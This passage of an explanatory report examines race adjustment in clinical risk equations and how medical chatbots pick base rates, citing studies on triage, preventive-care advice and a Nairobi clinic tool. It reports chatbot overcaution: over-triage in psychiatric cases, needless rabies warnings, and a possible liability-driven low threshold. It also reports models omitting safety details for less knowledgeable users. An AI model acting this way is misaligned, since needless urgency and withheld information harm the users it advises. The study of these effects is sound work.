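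Kanis and colleagues, some of whom helped to build FRAX, reply that the factors reflect real differences. In the studies the task force itself reviewed, Black women had up to 70% fewer hip fractures than white women. Higher bone density explains only part of this, because Black Americans still have about half the risk at the same density, age and sex. Leaving out race would therefore make the predictions worse by at least as much as leaving out previous fractures. It would also lead doctors to prescribe many women a drug they don't need. For Asian women, the drugs carry a higher risk of a rare thigh bone fracture, so H is larger and the threshold should, if anything, be higher.

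Kanis and colleagues make the stronger case on prediction. A broken hip is hard to overlook, so missed diagnoses are unlikely to explain such a large gap. In Manitoba, the American calculators accounted for 92% of the difference in major fractures between Black and white women with similar Canadian scores, and 86% of the difference for Asian women. But only 356 of the Manitoba women were Black, and none of them broke a hip, so those records cannot be used to test the factor for hip fractures. Kanis and colleagues agree that the American calculators need newer data and lack versions for American Indians and people of mixed race.

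Kanis and colleagues also point out that American doctors already use a race-neutral rule. Guidelines recommend treatment for any postmenopausal woman whose bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below that of an average young woman. At exactly this density, a 65-year-old woman with no other risk factors has an 18% risk of a major fracture within ten years if she is white and a 7.5% risk if she is Black. The rule recommends treatment for both. Kanis and colleagues consider this unfair to the Black woman, who accepts the same side effects for less than half the benefit. Someone who cares more about equal access to treatment could consider it fair.

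### Who gained and lost from the new kidney equation

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. The result is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a low eGFR means that the kidneys are filtering slowly. The 2009 equation used creatinine, age, sex and whether the patient was Black (Walther, Winkelmayer and Navaneethan, 2022, *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications*). It raised Black patients' results by about 16%. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* traces this increase to a conjecture that Black Americans have more muscle, and so more creatinine in their blood at the same level of kidney function.

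The race adjustment could delay a Black patient's transplant. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, American patients can start to accrue waiting time once their eGFR falls below 20. The adjustment raised a Black patient's result of 18 to almost 21, so the patient could not start accruing time until their kidneys got worse.

The 2021 equation leaves race out. Its developers refitted it to all patients together, so it lowers the estimates for Black patients and raises them for everyone else. *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* compared it with the old equation in about 1.5 million adults in the US military health system. The number with moderate or severe kidney disease rose by 58% among Black adults, from 4,147 to 6,556, and fell by 30% among other adults, from 27,596 to 19,213. In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease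 Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults nationwide would lose the diagnosis. He objects that the old equation already led to the same recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same directly measured kidney function.

Transplant centres also had to give Black candidates credit for waiting time they had lost. At the hospital studied in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 274 people were eligible and 109 received credit, averaging 2.7 years. Another 104 received none because the necessary laboratory records were missing. Donated kidneys are scarce, so the credit presumably moved other patients back on the waiting list.

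The change could also disadvantage some Black patients. In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) cite warnings that lower estimates may lead doctors to reject more Black people as kidney donors and give Black patients lower doses of chemotherapy. They also cite evidence that race adjustment had given more Black patients access to metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors avoid prescribing when kidney function is poor.

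A better measurement could avoid much of this trade-off. In a comparison that Manski and colleagues describe, many race-free equations misclassified more patients than equations with race did, but one that used cystatin C, another substance in the blood, did not. Once an equation includes cystatin C, race adds little or nothing.

### What counts as a normal lung

Lung equations have used race to define what is normal rather than to predict harm. A patient blows into a spirometer, which measures how much air comes out in the first second. The doctor compares this volume with the one an equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Equations from 2012 also matched patients by race. The 2022 equations, called GLI Global, instead average four racial groups with equal weight.

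Suppose the old equations predict 3.5 litres for a white man and 3.0 for a Black man of the same age and height, and the new ones predict 3.3 for both. If anything below 80% of the prediction is abnormal, a Black man who breathes out 2.6 litres moves from normal (87%) to abnormal (79%), and a white man who breathes out 2.7 litres moves from abnormal (77%) to normal (82%). *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found the same pattern in real test results. Under the new equations, 22.8% of Black people received a more severe rating and 19.3% of white people a less severe one. Fewer than 1% of either group moved the other way.

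A worse lung function rating can get someone treatment or money, but it can also keep them out of a job. Projections from national survey data suggest that, with a race-neutral calculator, disability payments to Black veterans would rise by about $1.1 billion a year and payments to white veterans would fall by about $0.5 billion. AHCJ's *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* notes that the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned these estimates. About 750,000 more Black adults who work around dust or fumes would fail the lung standard for firefighters, though presumably most of them don't plan to become firefighters. Surgeons are less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from a Black patient when they see race-neutral results, which may deny some patients a cure and spare others a dangerous operation.

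Race adjustment has protected workers before. In 1978, American rules on cotton dust required it so that employers would not turn away Black applicants because of their lung test results.

Even with race removed from the equations, the right comparison group depends on why Black Americans have lower lung volumes on average. Comparing Black patients only with one another hides damage if the cause is harmful exposure, such as polluted air, while comparing them with white people finds disease where there is none if the cause is a harmless difference in build. The old equations treated the whole gap as normal. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that the new ones work as if 62% of it came from social and environmental harm, whereas their own earlier research put the share at about 26%. Nobody chose the 62% figure, which results from giving four groups equal weight.

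Predictive accuracy cannot show which equation is right. Adibi and Sadatsafavi also tried a deliberately bad equation that predicts the same lung volume for everyone, regardless of age, sex or height. Among people with lung disease or at risk of it, this equation predicted death within ten years with a c statistic of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for the new equations and 0.60 for the old ones. It probably did well because lung volume falls with age, so an unadjusted volume partly reflects age.

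A better argument for the new equations is that a given lung volume seems to carry about the same risk of death for Black and white people, so doctors have reason to want a score that implies the same risk for both. But if Black adults have lower volumes on average, such a score will also be lower for them on average, and an employer who uses it will reject more of them. The race-specific score avoids this by giving a Black applicant the same rating as a white applicant with a larger volume, but then the same rating no longer implies the same risk. As long as average volumes differ, no single score can both imply the same risk for each group and have the same average in each.

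### Whether more information always helps

Manski and colleagues argue that patients of all races do best when doctors use every attribute that predicts illness, including race. Their proof builds on the threshold argument. Suppose two equally large groups differ only in race, with disease risks of 4% and 16%, and that H is 8 and B is 92, so the threshold is 8%. Treating someone with risk p then has an expected benefit of

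92p − 8(1 − p) = 100p − 8.

A doctor who ignores race estimates a 10% risk for everyone and treats them all. The first group loses 4 points per person and the second gains 8, for an average gain of 2. A doctor who uses race treats only the second group, which still gains 8 points per person, while the first group loses nothing. The average gain rises to 4, and nobody is worse off in expectation. In general, the improvement equals the share of patients whose treatment changes multiplied by their average gain from the change. It can't be negative, because the doctor can always ignore a fact that makes no difference.

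But the improvement can be zero. If the risks were 9% and 11%, using race would make the predictions more accurate without changing anyone's treatment. Even when treatment does change, patients close to the threshold gain little, because acting and waiting are nearly equally good for them. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, found that race and ethnicity made diabetes predictions substantially more accurate but only modestly more useful. When the benefit is that small, a fairly weak objection could justify leaving race out. The fracture score is a harder case, because its factors change the risk by half or more.

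The proof also assumes that doctors know the true risk in each group, that the recorded outcome is the one that matters to patients, and that treating one patient does not affect another. Each assumption can fail. For example, when groups are small, their estimated risks are unreliable, and adding a group attribute can make predictions worse for some of the people it describes.

### When the records are worse for one group

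Poor data can be a reason to use race adjustment, though they are also a common reason to distrust it. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults, most of them recruited at community health centres in the southeastern United States. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history of the disease, compared with 8.4% of white participants, although Black participants had slightly more cancer. Black participants were also more likely to say that they didn't know their family history.

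A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for white participants and not at all for Black participants. This is probably because "no family history" often means that nobody asked or nobody knew. If many people without a recorded history actually have one, the difference in cancer risk between people with and without a recorded history shrinks.

Zink and colleagues found that a race-blind model, which has to give family history the same weight for everyone, underestimated risk for Black people with no recorded family history. When they let the model use race and weight family history differently for each group, the c statistic rose only from 0.606 to 0.613, but the predictions were better calibrated for both groups. Black people made up 69% of the participants, and their share of the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, so more of them would presumably be offered screening.

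This undermines the assumption that race adjustment always moves Black patients down the list. Bad records may not explain the whole effect, because Black participants may also have had risks that nobody recorded. But the result held when Zink and colleagues accounted for education, income and insurance. They regard the adjustment as a way to cope with poor data, and would prefer better data.

Race adjustment cannot correct bias in the outcome an algorithm predicts. Some algorithms predict a stand-in for the outcome that matters, and Manski and colleagues note that this causes bias when the gap between the two differs by race. Suppose a model uses patients' past use of health care to measure how much care they need. Two groups are equally ill, but one uses 30% less care because its members live further from a clinic. If the model includes each patient's group, it can predict this difference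 in use more accurately, and it will rate the group that uses less care as healthier. The extra information improves predictions of use but leads to worse decisions about who needs care. Manski and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases from their proof.

The same worry applies when the outcome is a doctor's decision. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* warns that including race could lead a model to underestimate some groups' chance of admission from an emergency department. If doctors had wrongly sent members of a group home in the past, the model's predictions would repeat that pattern. The paper suggests that race may be more useful for checking a model's fairness than for making its predictions.

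### What the categories mean

A race factor also works only if "Black" means roughly the same thing where researchers built the score and where doctors use it. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* notes that the Black participants in one set of kidney studies were African Americans, while those in another came from France, Ivory Coast and Congo. Fracture risk is much higher among Black Americans than among Black people in Africa, according to Kanis and colleagues. A woman who has just moved from Lagos to Chicago would still get the factor of 0.43. A woman with one Black and one white parent has to choose between 0.43 and 1, though nothing suggests either is right for her.

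The data behind the lung equations have a similar problem. At some study sites, investigators assigned every participant the same race, and all the data for the African American category came from the United States. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries in which 22% to 43% of respondents did not see themselves in the categories that existing scores offer.

Kanis and colleagues answer that an inaccurate input can still be useful. People understate how much they drink, but they do so consistently enough for reported drinking to predict fractures. This is a fair reply for people who resemble those in the original data, but it doesn't help the woman from Lagos, whose category doesn't mean what it meant in that data.

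Measuring whatever race stands in for would be better than using race itself. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) proposes a method for lung equations, in which researchers build models from individual measurements without race and check on separate datasets whether they match models that include it. Measuring cystatin C has largely achieved this for kidney equations. The substitutes for race are weaker for fractures. In Manitoba, hip axis length explained about half of the difference in major fractures between Black and white women, but no single measurement explained more than a third of the difference for Asian women. Genetic ancestry would probably not be a good replacement either, since genetics can so far account for only a small part of fracture risk, according to Kanis and colleagues.

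### Fairness and the comparison with sex

*Predictably unequal* separates predictions that help someone choose their own treatment from predictions that decide who gets something everybody wants, such as a donor organ or release from jail. A Black woman with a low fracture risk loses nothing if her doctor correctly advises against a drug, but a race adjustment that makes a Black patient's kidneys seem healthier may lose that patient a place in the transplant queue. Manski and colleagues' argument applies to the woman's choice but not to the queue, where one patient's gain is another's loss.

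Some critics object to race adjustment even when it helps the patient. Jones says in The EDU Ledger that using race in medicine "provides a precedent for people to think that race is real". This harm falls on society, so it does not appear in a calculation about individual patients. Manski and Mullahy reply that doctors will need race only until they can measure things like exposure to pollution. Patients seem less troubled than the critics. In the survey of 43 countries, 75% of respondents were comfortable with race or ethnicity as an input to clinical scores, but only 47% were comfortable with their postcode, which some designers use as a substitute for race.

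Sex is an input to the fracture, kidney and lung equations, and hardly anyone proposes to remove it. Kanis and colleagues consider this inconsistent with proposals to remove race. Hip fractures are 1.65 times as common in American women as in American men, and 2.33 times as common in white Americans as in Black Americans, so race matters more to the prediction than sex does.

Predictive strength does not explain why people treat sex and race so differently, but there are other reasons. Sex is a far more stable category than race from one country to another, and about half of most populations are women, so researchers can estimate its effect precisely. Some of that effect also has a well-understood cause, such as bone loss after menopause. Race stands in for a changing mixture of ancestry, income, surroundings and discrimination, and a score that treats the resulting differences as normal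 may help to hide an injustice. Doctors have done this deliberately in the past. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician who defended slavery, used a spirometer to claim that Black people's lungs had a "deficiency" of 20%.

These are differences of degree, and sex can fail the same tests. If doctors miss a disease more often in women, a score trained on those doctors' diagnoses will underestimate women's risk, and including sex as an input will make the error worse.

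## Which population a language model assumes

A doctor who distrusts a clinical score can find out whose data it came from. The Pooled Cohort Equations, for example, came with a published description of the people studied, and FRAX users select a country before they get a risk estimate. A chatbot has no published cohort. If a user asks how likely it is that their chest pain is a heart attack, it may answer "about 5%", but nobody, including the developer, can name the group in which 5% of such cases are heart attacks.

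A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. That text is the first source of the model's base rates, and people don't write about diseases in proportion to how often they occur. Rare, dramatic diseases get more attention than common, unremarkable ones, and rich countries publish more medical research than poor ones. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024), a study of how online text links diseases with race and gender, points out that developers also rarely disclose the text they used.

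Developers then train the model further on example answers and on people's ratings of its answers. A rater who practises medicine in Boston will presumably prefer answers that suit patients in Boston. Finally, the conversation and any instructions that a company places ahead of it supply clues, such as the user's language or country. Nobody states the resulting population, so researchers have to infer it from the model's output.

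### Hidden base rates in older models

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, tried to do this with models that are now long out of date. They inserted each of 89 diseases into ten sentence templates, such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups. A language model scores any sentence by how likely its words are. The researchers used these scores to rank the groups for each disease, then compared the rankings with official American prevalence figures, which were usable for only 15 of the 89 diseases.

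They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of groups that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and random rankings average 0. Across all the publicly available models and languages, the median was −0.05 and the best was 0.33, so even the best put only about two thirds of the pairs in the right order.

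The training text partly explains this. In the Pile, a large public collection of English text, white people were the racial group mentioned most often near 87 of the 89 diseases, but in official figures Indigenous people often had the highest prevalence. Models trained only on the Pile mostly ranked groups in an order closer to how often the text mentioned them than to real prevalence. However, the group they ranked first was often not the one mentioned most, so even someone with the full training text could not work out a model's base rates by counting words.

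However, the comparison with real prevalence has a weakness, because "patients are usually white" describes who the patients are, while prevalence measures how common the disease is within each group. Suppose a disease affects 10% of a town's 100 Indigenous residents and 6% of its 6,000 white residents. The town then has 10 Indigenous patients and 360 white ones. A model that scored "patients are usually white" highest would be right about the sentence, but the test would count its ranking as wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could also have tested the models by asking for prevalence figures directly.

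Their results on language are harder to explain away, because the correct ranking of American patients is the same whether the sentence is in English or French. The Llama 2 and Mistral models tended to favour Black people in English and Spanish, and white people in Chinese and French. The Qwen 1.5 models, whose training text was mostly English and Chinese, favoured Asian people in those two languages and Black people in Spanish and French. A bilingual user could therefore have changed the assumed population just by switching languages.

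Later training did not correct the rankings. In English, every further-trained version of the largest Llama 2 model shifted towards women and away from Black people, without getting closer to real prevalence. The shifts mostly occurred only in the language of the examples and ratings used in later training. Chen and colleagues suspect that the text used in initial training matters more. If so, a developer can't easily fix a model's base rates by hiring better raters.

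### Varying the patient, the nationality and the wording

Newer tests measure how a model's output changes when the person or the phrasing changes. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on different collections of text, one of them made up entirely of health material. Models trained on the health collection overprescribed opioids for American Indian, Alaska Native, Middle Eastern and North African patients, and underprescribed them for elderly patients. Models trained on general web text showed different patterns, so restricting the text to health material changed the biases but did not remove them.

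A prescription depends on both a probability and a threshold for acting on it, so this test can't show which of them differed. A model might prescribe fewer opioids to elderly patients because its training text links old age with dangerous side effects, which could be a reasonable estimate of risk. It might also do so because the text describes doctors who take old people's pain less seriously, in which case it would be applying a higher threshold for treating the same pain.

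*CLINIC* (2025), a test of health answers in many languages, examined whether models disproportionately associate symptoms, conditions or medical roles with particular nationalities. Models specialised for medicine had the most skewed associations, and proprietary models generally had the least. Less skew is probably better for medical roles such as surgeon, but it isn't always better for diseases. Malaria is more common in Nigeria than in Norway, so a model that associated it equally with both nationalities would be wrong about at least one of them.

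How a user writes also affects what a model tells them. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned 60 low-risk health questions into 4,320 prompts, in Chinese and English, with formal or colloquial wording and with or without signs of medical knowledge. They gave these to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But when the wording suggested little medical knowledge, all five models left out more information, including details about when a symptom becomes dangerous and what to do next.

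The difference was small, between 0.08 and 0.15 points on a five-point scale when the questions were in formal English. The effect of language varied across models, and the two models from Chinese companies did no better in Chinese. Still, the medical need behind each pair of questions was identical, so the difference in wording did not justify leaving anything out. The users who received less information were also the least likely to notice what was missing.

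None of these tests directly checks a model's probabilities against local frequencies. A researcher could describe the same 60-year-old woman as living in Lagos and then in London, ask the model for her risk of a stroke in each case, and compare both answers with local records. But many places have no such records. Even in the United States, Chen and colleagues found usable figures for only a sixth of the diseases they studied.

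### Advice that matches American guidelines

Comparing a model's advice with an official recommendation is easier. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) did this for all 142 recommendations that the US Preventive Services Task Force had published by May 2025. The Task Force is a panel that grades screening tests, preventive drugs and counselling by their net benefit. The study tested 35 models, 28 in 2025 and 10 in 2026, with three tested in both years.

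| Share of answers matching the Task Force | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, ordinary question | 67% | 88% |
| Worst model, ordinary question | 45% | 50% |
| Best model, asked to grade the measure | 86% | 94% |

The best model in 2026 reached 96% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Most mismatches occurred because models avoided a definite recommendation, not because they recommended the wrong thing. This fits the last row of the table, since models matched the official grades more often than they gave the corresponding advice. (In 58 of the 142 cases, the Task Force's own position is that the evidence is insufficient. Telling the user this is different from telling them to ask a doctor.)

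Another language model judged whether each answer matched. Johnson and Gaissmaier ran this judge twice and counted only the cases where its two verdicts agreed. The counted verdicts were therefore consistent, but the judge could have made the same mistake both times.

The questions also gave the models the right reference class. Each simulated user mentioned the relevant facts and belonged to the population that the recommendation covered. For example, a 70-year-old man who has smoked asks about screening for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. A real user might not mention that he has smoked. The study therefore shows how well models apply a recommendation to someone who clearly fits it, but provides little evidence about how they would find the right group for someone who doesn't.

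Advice that matches the Task Force's recommendations may not be good advice for a user outside the United States. The Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years for women aged 40 to 74, while the British health service invites women every three years from about age 50 to 71. If a 42-year-old in London asks whether she should have a mammogram, "yes" agrees with the American recommendation but not with the British programme. Her risk of breast cancer may be much the same in either country. The recommendations could differ mostly because the two countries weigh early detection against false alarms and cost differently, and so set different thresholds for screening.

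In other cases the probability differs between countries. Suppose 40 in 1,000 older men who have smoked have an aneurysm in one country, and 10 in 1,000 do in another. A screening programme in the second country would need four times as many scans to find each aneurysm. The two countries might rightly give different advice even if they valued every outcome the same.

Matching the Task Force is a sensible goal for a chatbot that advises Americans. In a country whose recommendations differ for a good reason, a model could improve its score and give worse advice. Since the example question doesn't mention a country, a high score may partly reflect a tendency to treat users as Americans. Testing this would require asking the same questions with a country added and marking the answers against that country's guidelines.

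### Adapting a model to clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried to make a general-purpose model's judgments reflect the local population. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the work of clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care. They have three years of training and a year's internship. The tool reads the notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore the advice.

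Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, published the instructions that adapt the model to these clinics. The instructions state that the clinics are in Nairobi and staffed by clinical officers. They list suitable drugs for urinary infections in Kenya and state that one common antibiotic is not a first choice there because it is used to manage tuberculosis. They also state that Zefcolin, despite its name, is a cough syrup and not a cephalosporin antibiotic.

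The model must also consider local disease patterns "without over-indexing on tropical diseases". This warning matters because Kenya is too broad a reference class for a patient in Nairobi. Clinicians often note that a patient has not travelled to a malaria zone, and they would have little reason to do so if malaria were common in the city. If the probability of malaria is 1% for a feverish patient who has stayed in Nairobi and 30% for one who has just returned from a malarial region, a symptom that triples the odds raises the first to about 3% and the second to about 56%. A model that assumed the higher probability for every Kenyan with a fever would recommend far too many malaria drugs.

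These instructions resemble the recalibration of FRAX for a new country, except that they use words instead of local rates. Penda's instructions for checking a diagnosis contain no disease frequencies, so the model still has to rely on its training for Nairobi's base rates. Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day and could presumably calculate many of these rates from its own records.

Besides the disease patterns, Penda adjusted the tool's alert thresholds in two ways that don't depend on how likely a disease is. In early tests, the tool gave red alerts whenever a clinician had left out parts of a patient's history. The missing details were often reasonable to ask about, but recording them all would have required too large a change in how the clinics worked, and clinicians start to ignore alerts that come too often. Penda therefore made the rule more lenient. It also told the model not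 to count a test as missing if only a larger hospital would normally do it.

In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians at 15 clinics, choosing the clinicians at random within each clinic. Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits and asked 108 doctors to review a sample of 5,666, without telling them which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

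Judging whether a visit contained an error also requires a standard from some particular place. Only 29 of the 108 reviewers were from Kenya, although all 108 knew that the visits took place there and what resources the clinics had. Two reviewers rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict. OpenAI funded the study and employed some of its authors. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

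A later trial led by independent researchers used a Kenyan standard. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Six family doctors registered in Kenya judged the outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

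The tool improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans, so it seems to have helped clinicians work better without measurably affecting patients' health. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, because the researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures. The panel also judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

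Agweyu and colleagues warn that models trained largely on data from rich countries may be poorly calibrated to disease patterns in poorer ones. Neither their trial nor the earlier study can show whether Penda's adaptation solved this problem, because both compared the adapted tool with no tool. A third group of clinicians using GPT-4o without the Kenyan instructions would have shown how much the adaptation contributed. Malaria would have been a natural test, but only 59 patients in the trial received malaria drugs, too few to reveal a modest difference in prescribing.

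Some clinicians surveyed thought the adaptation was incomplete. They asked for Kenyan guidelines on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure, and for advice that accounted for which drugs they could get. These complaints are useful partly because the clinicians knew the local population. Someone using a chatbot alone at home would be less likely to notice that its advice was meant for patients elsewhere.

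### Models trained on health records

A model can have a declared population if its developers train it on patients' records instead of general text. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, Delphi-2M. It works much like a language model, but it predicts a person's next diagnosis and when it will come, instead of the next word. It estimates the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from past diagnoses, age, sex and a few facts such as smoking and body weight. Its training data came from about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British research project.

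The researchers then tested Delphi-2M on the records of 1.9 million Danes without changing the model. It still ranked people usefully by risk, though somewhat less accurately than in Britain. Nobody could run such a clean test on a chatbot, because its training text may already include Danish health statistics. But Denmark is a fairly easy test because, like Britain, it is a rich northern European country with public health care. Success there is little evidence that the model would work in Nairobi.

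A model's stated population may still not represent the wider public. UK Biobank recruited volunteers aged about 40 to 70, and only around 5% of the people it invited took part. The volunteers were healthier than average, and by their early seventies they were dying at roughly half the rate of the general population. A model trained on their records could therefore underestimate risks for other British people of the same age. Researchers know about this bias and can correct for it with national death rates, but a chatbot trained on general text may have an equally large bias that nobody has found.

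A chatbot with access to a user's own records would not have to guess the user's age, medication or earlier illnesses, so it could use a much narrower reference class. For frequent events, the user's own past may be the best reference class. If someone has had 24 migraines in the past year, two a month is probably a better forecast than the average for people of their age.

A person's own records aren't enough to estimate their risk of a first heart attack. A 60-year-old with no heart attacks on record could still have one. The records might show high blood pressure and diabetes, but only other people's outcomes can show how much these raise the risk and whether their effects multiply. Even with complete medical records for the 70-year-old woman who moved from China to Sweden, a doctor would have to decide whether Chinese or Swedish fracture rates suit her better.

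Medical records can also mislead when they are incomplete. A patient with a blank history may be healthy or may have been unable to afford a doctor. Similarly, "no family history" of cancer sometimes meant only that nobody had asked. If a model learned from well-insured patients that few diagnoses mean low risk, it would underestimate the risk for people who rarely see a doctor. Even a complete record is unlikely to show how the patient would weigh an unnecessary night in hospital against a missed emergency.

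## How cautious chatbots are and for whom

A chatbot whose level of caution is set for a whole population weighs missed emergencies against needless care in the same way for every user, so it can give some users the wrong advice even when it judges their symptoms correctly.

### Why a chatbot might be too cautious

Suppose a user's chest pain has a 2% chance of being a heart attack. For this user, a necessary hospital visit has a benefit of 95 and a needless one has a harm of 5, so the action threshold is 5%. The risk is below that threshold, so an ordinary appointment is enough, but a chatbot might still tell the user to go to hospital at once.

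It might do so because it overestimates the chance of a heart attack, putting it at 8%. Or it might estimate the chance correctly but use too low a threshold, such as 1%. Concern about liability could lead a developer to such a threshold, because it may be sued over a missed heart attack but doesn't pay for needless hospital visits. If it counts only a fifth of the harm of a needless visit, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 95), or about 1%. Unlike a developer that had misjudged its users' interests, one protecting itself would not want to correct this.

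The advice is the same in each case, so researchers need further evidence to tell the causes apart. They could ask the chatbot for a probability and compare it with the records of similar patients. They could also tell it the probability, for instance by saying that a doctor has put the risk at 2%. If the chatbot still recommends the hospital, its threshold is probably too low.

Liability is harder to detect. Researchers could change what is at stake for the user, for example by saying that the user lives six hours from the nearest hospital. A threshold chosen for the user's sake should then rise, while one chosen to protect the company should stay the same, because the company's costs haven't changed. But the threshold would also stay the same if a well-meaning developer used one threshold for everybody. Telling these two explanations apart would probably take internal documents or a comparison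 of the same model in places with different liability laws.

Sometimes the cause of a chatbot's caution is obvious. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about a deep cut from a softball bat, asked by a user who had heard that bats carry rabies. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually told the user to seek immediate medical attention and explained the danger of rabies from bats. Qwen3-235B gave similar answers, while GPT-5 pointed out that sports equipment does not carry rabies. When the probability of rabies is zero, even the lowest threshold doesn't justify treating someone for it, so Gemini and Qwen must have overestimated the probability.

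### Fifteen chatbots and 112 psychiatric cases

The broadest recent test is *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026). It started with 28 combinations of a psychiatric condition and a danger, such as depression in a parent of young children. GPT-5.4 wrote four cases of increasing urgency for each combination, and a psychiatrist checked all 112. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each case into a message from the patient or someone close to them, with every fact needed to judge its urgency. The chatbots had to choose one of four levels of care. Almost all the tests took place in March 2026, and the models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4.

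| Care the case needed | Right level | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care or a routine appointment | 46.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Assessment within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Immediate assessment | 94.5% | – | 5.5% |

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, and each time they recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. Of their 786 total errors, 763 (97.1%) were towards more urgent care.

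The 5.5% is an average over models that differed widely. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B together missed 14 of their 56 emergencies, or 25%. The other thirteen chatbots missed 9 of 359, or 2.5%, and seven of them missed none. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to be more over-cautious elsewhere, as expected if they differed mainly in their thresholds.

The misses were also concentrated in a few cases. Seven chatbots underestimated the case of a person with panic disorder who had barely eaten for five days and could not stay safe alone. Five underestimated the case of a person with dementia and sudden delirium who was refusing food, fluids and essential medication. The chatbots often described the danger correctly, then chose the lower level because the person had no suicidal plan or was not violent. They seem to have relied too heavily on the best-known signs of an emergency. They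 reported high confidence in all 23 misses, so their stated confidence did not help identify the errors.

Some of the apparent over-caution may come from the answer key. Fifty clinicians rated the same cases, and pairs of them agreed only 63% of the time. Where they largely agreed, they sometimes chose a more urgent level than the one GPT-5.4 had aimed for. On those cases, scoring the chatbots against the clinicians instead of the original key lowered the over-triage rate from 36.1% to 23.1%. But by that standard the chatbots also missed more emergencies, 35 of 430 (8.1%). Few of the clinicians are known to specialize in the subject. Only one was recorded as a psychiatrist, and the specialty of 38 was unknown or unclear. Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, paid for the ratings and employs two of the study's authors.

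The chatbots were about as cautious without the four-level scale. When the researchers asked only for one sentence of advice, the chatbots recognised 96.2% of emergencies, and 39.6% of all answers were too urgent.

The study gives little reason to assume that models released since March 2026 are better calibrated. It included an older and a newer model from each of four families. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 7 points from Grok-3 to Grok-4, but it fell by 5 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6 and by 3 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

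### Poor ranking or a shifted threshold

A chatbot can choose the wrong level of care because it misjudges which cases are more urgent, or because it ranks the cases well but sets the cutoffs between levels in the wrong places. Weilnhammer and colleagues distinguished these errors in three ways.

They first measured how well each chatbot ordered the cases, using a version of Kendall's tau, on which 1 means perfect agreement. The scores ranged only from 0.79 to 0.87, while the share of correct answers ranged from 42% to 72%. Chatbots that ordered the cases better were not reliably more accurate.

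Next, they fitted a statistical model in which each chatbot places cases on a scale of urgency and uses three cutoffs to divide the scale into four levels. The model fitted the answers much better when each chatbot had its own cutoffs. Letting the chatbots also differ in how sharply they told the levels apart barely improved the fit.

Finally, the researchers worked out a rule for each chatbot that relabelled its answers without changing their order of urgency. For example, a rule might turn every "within a week" into "routine". They then tested the rules on new messages that GPT-5.4 wrote about the same cases. Across the 13 chatbots still available, average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and none recognised fewer emergencies.

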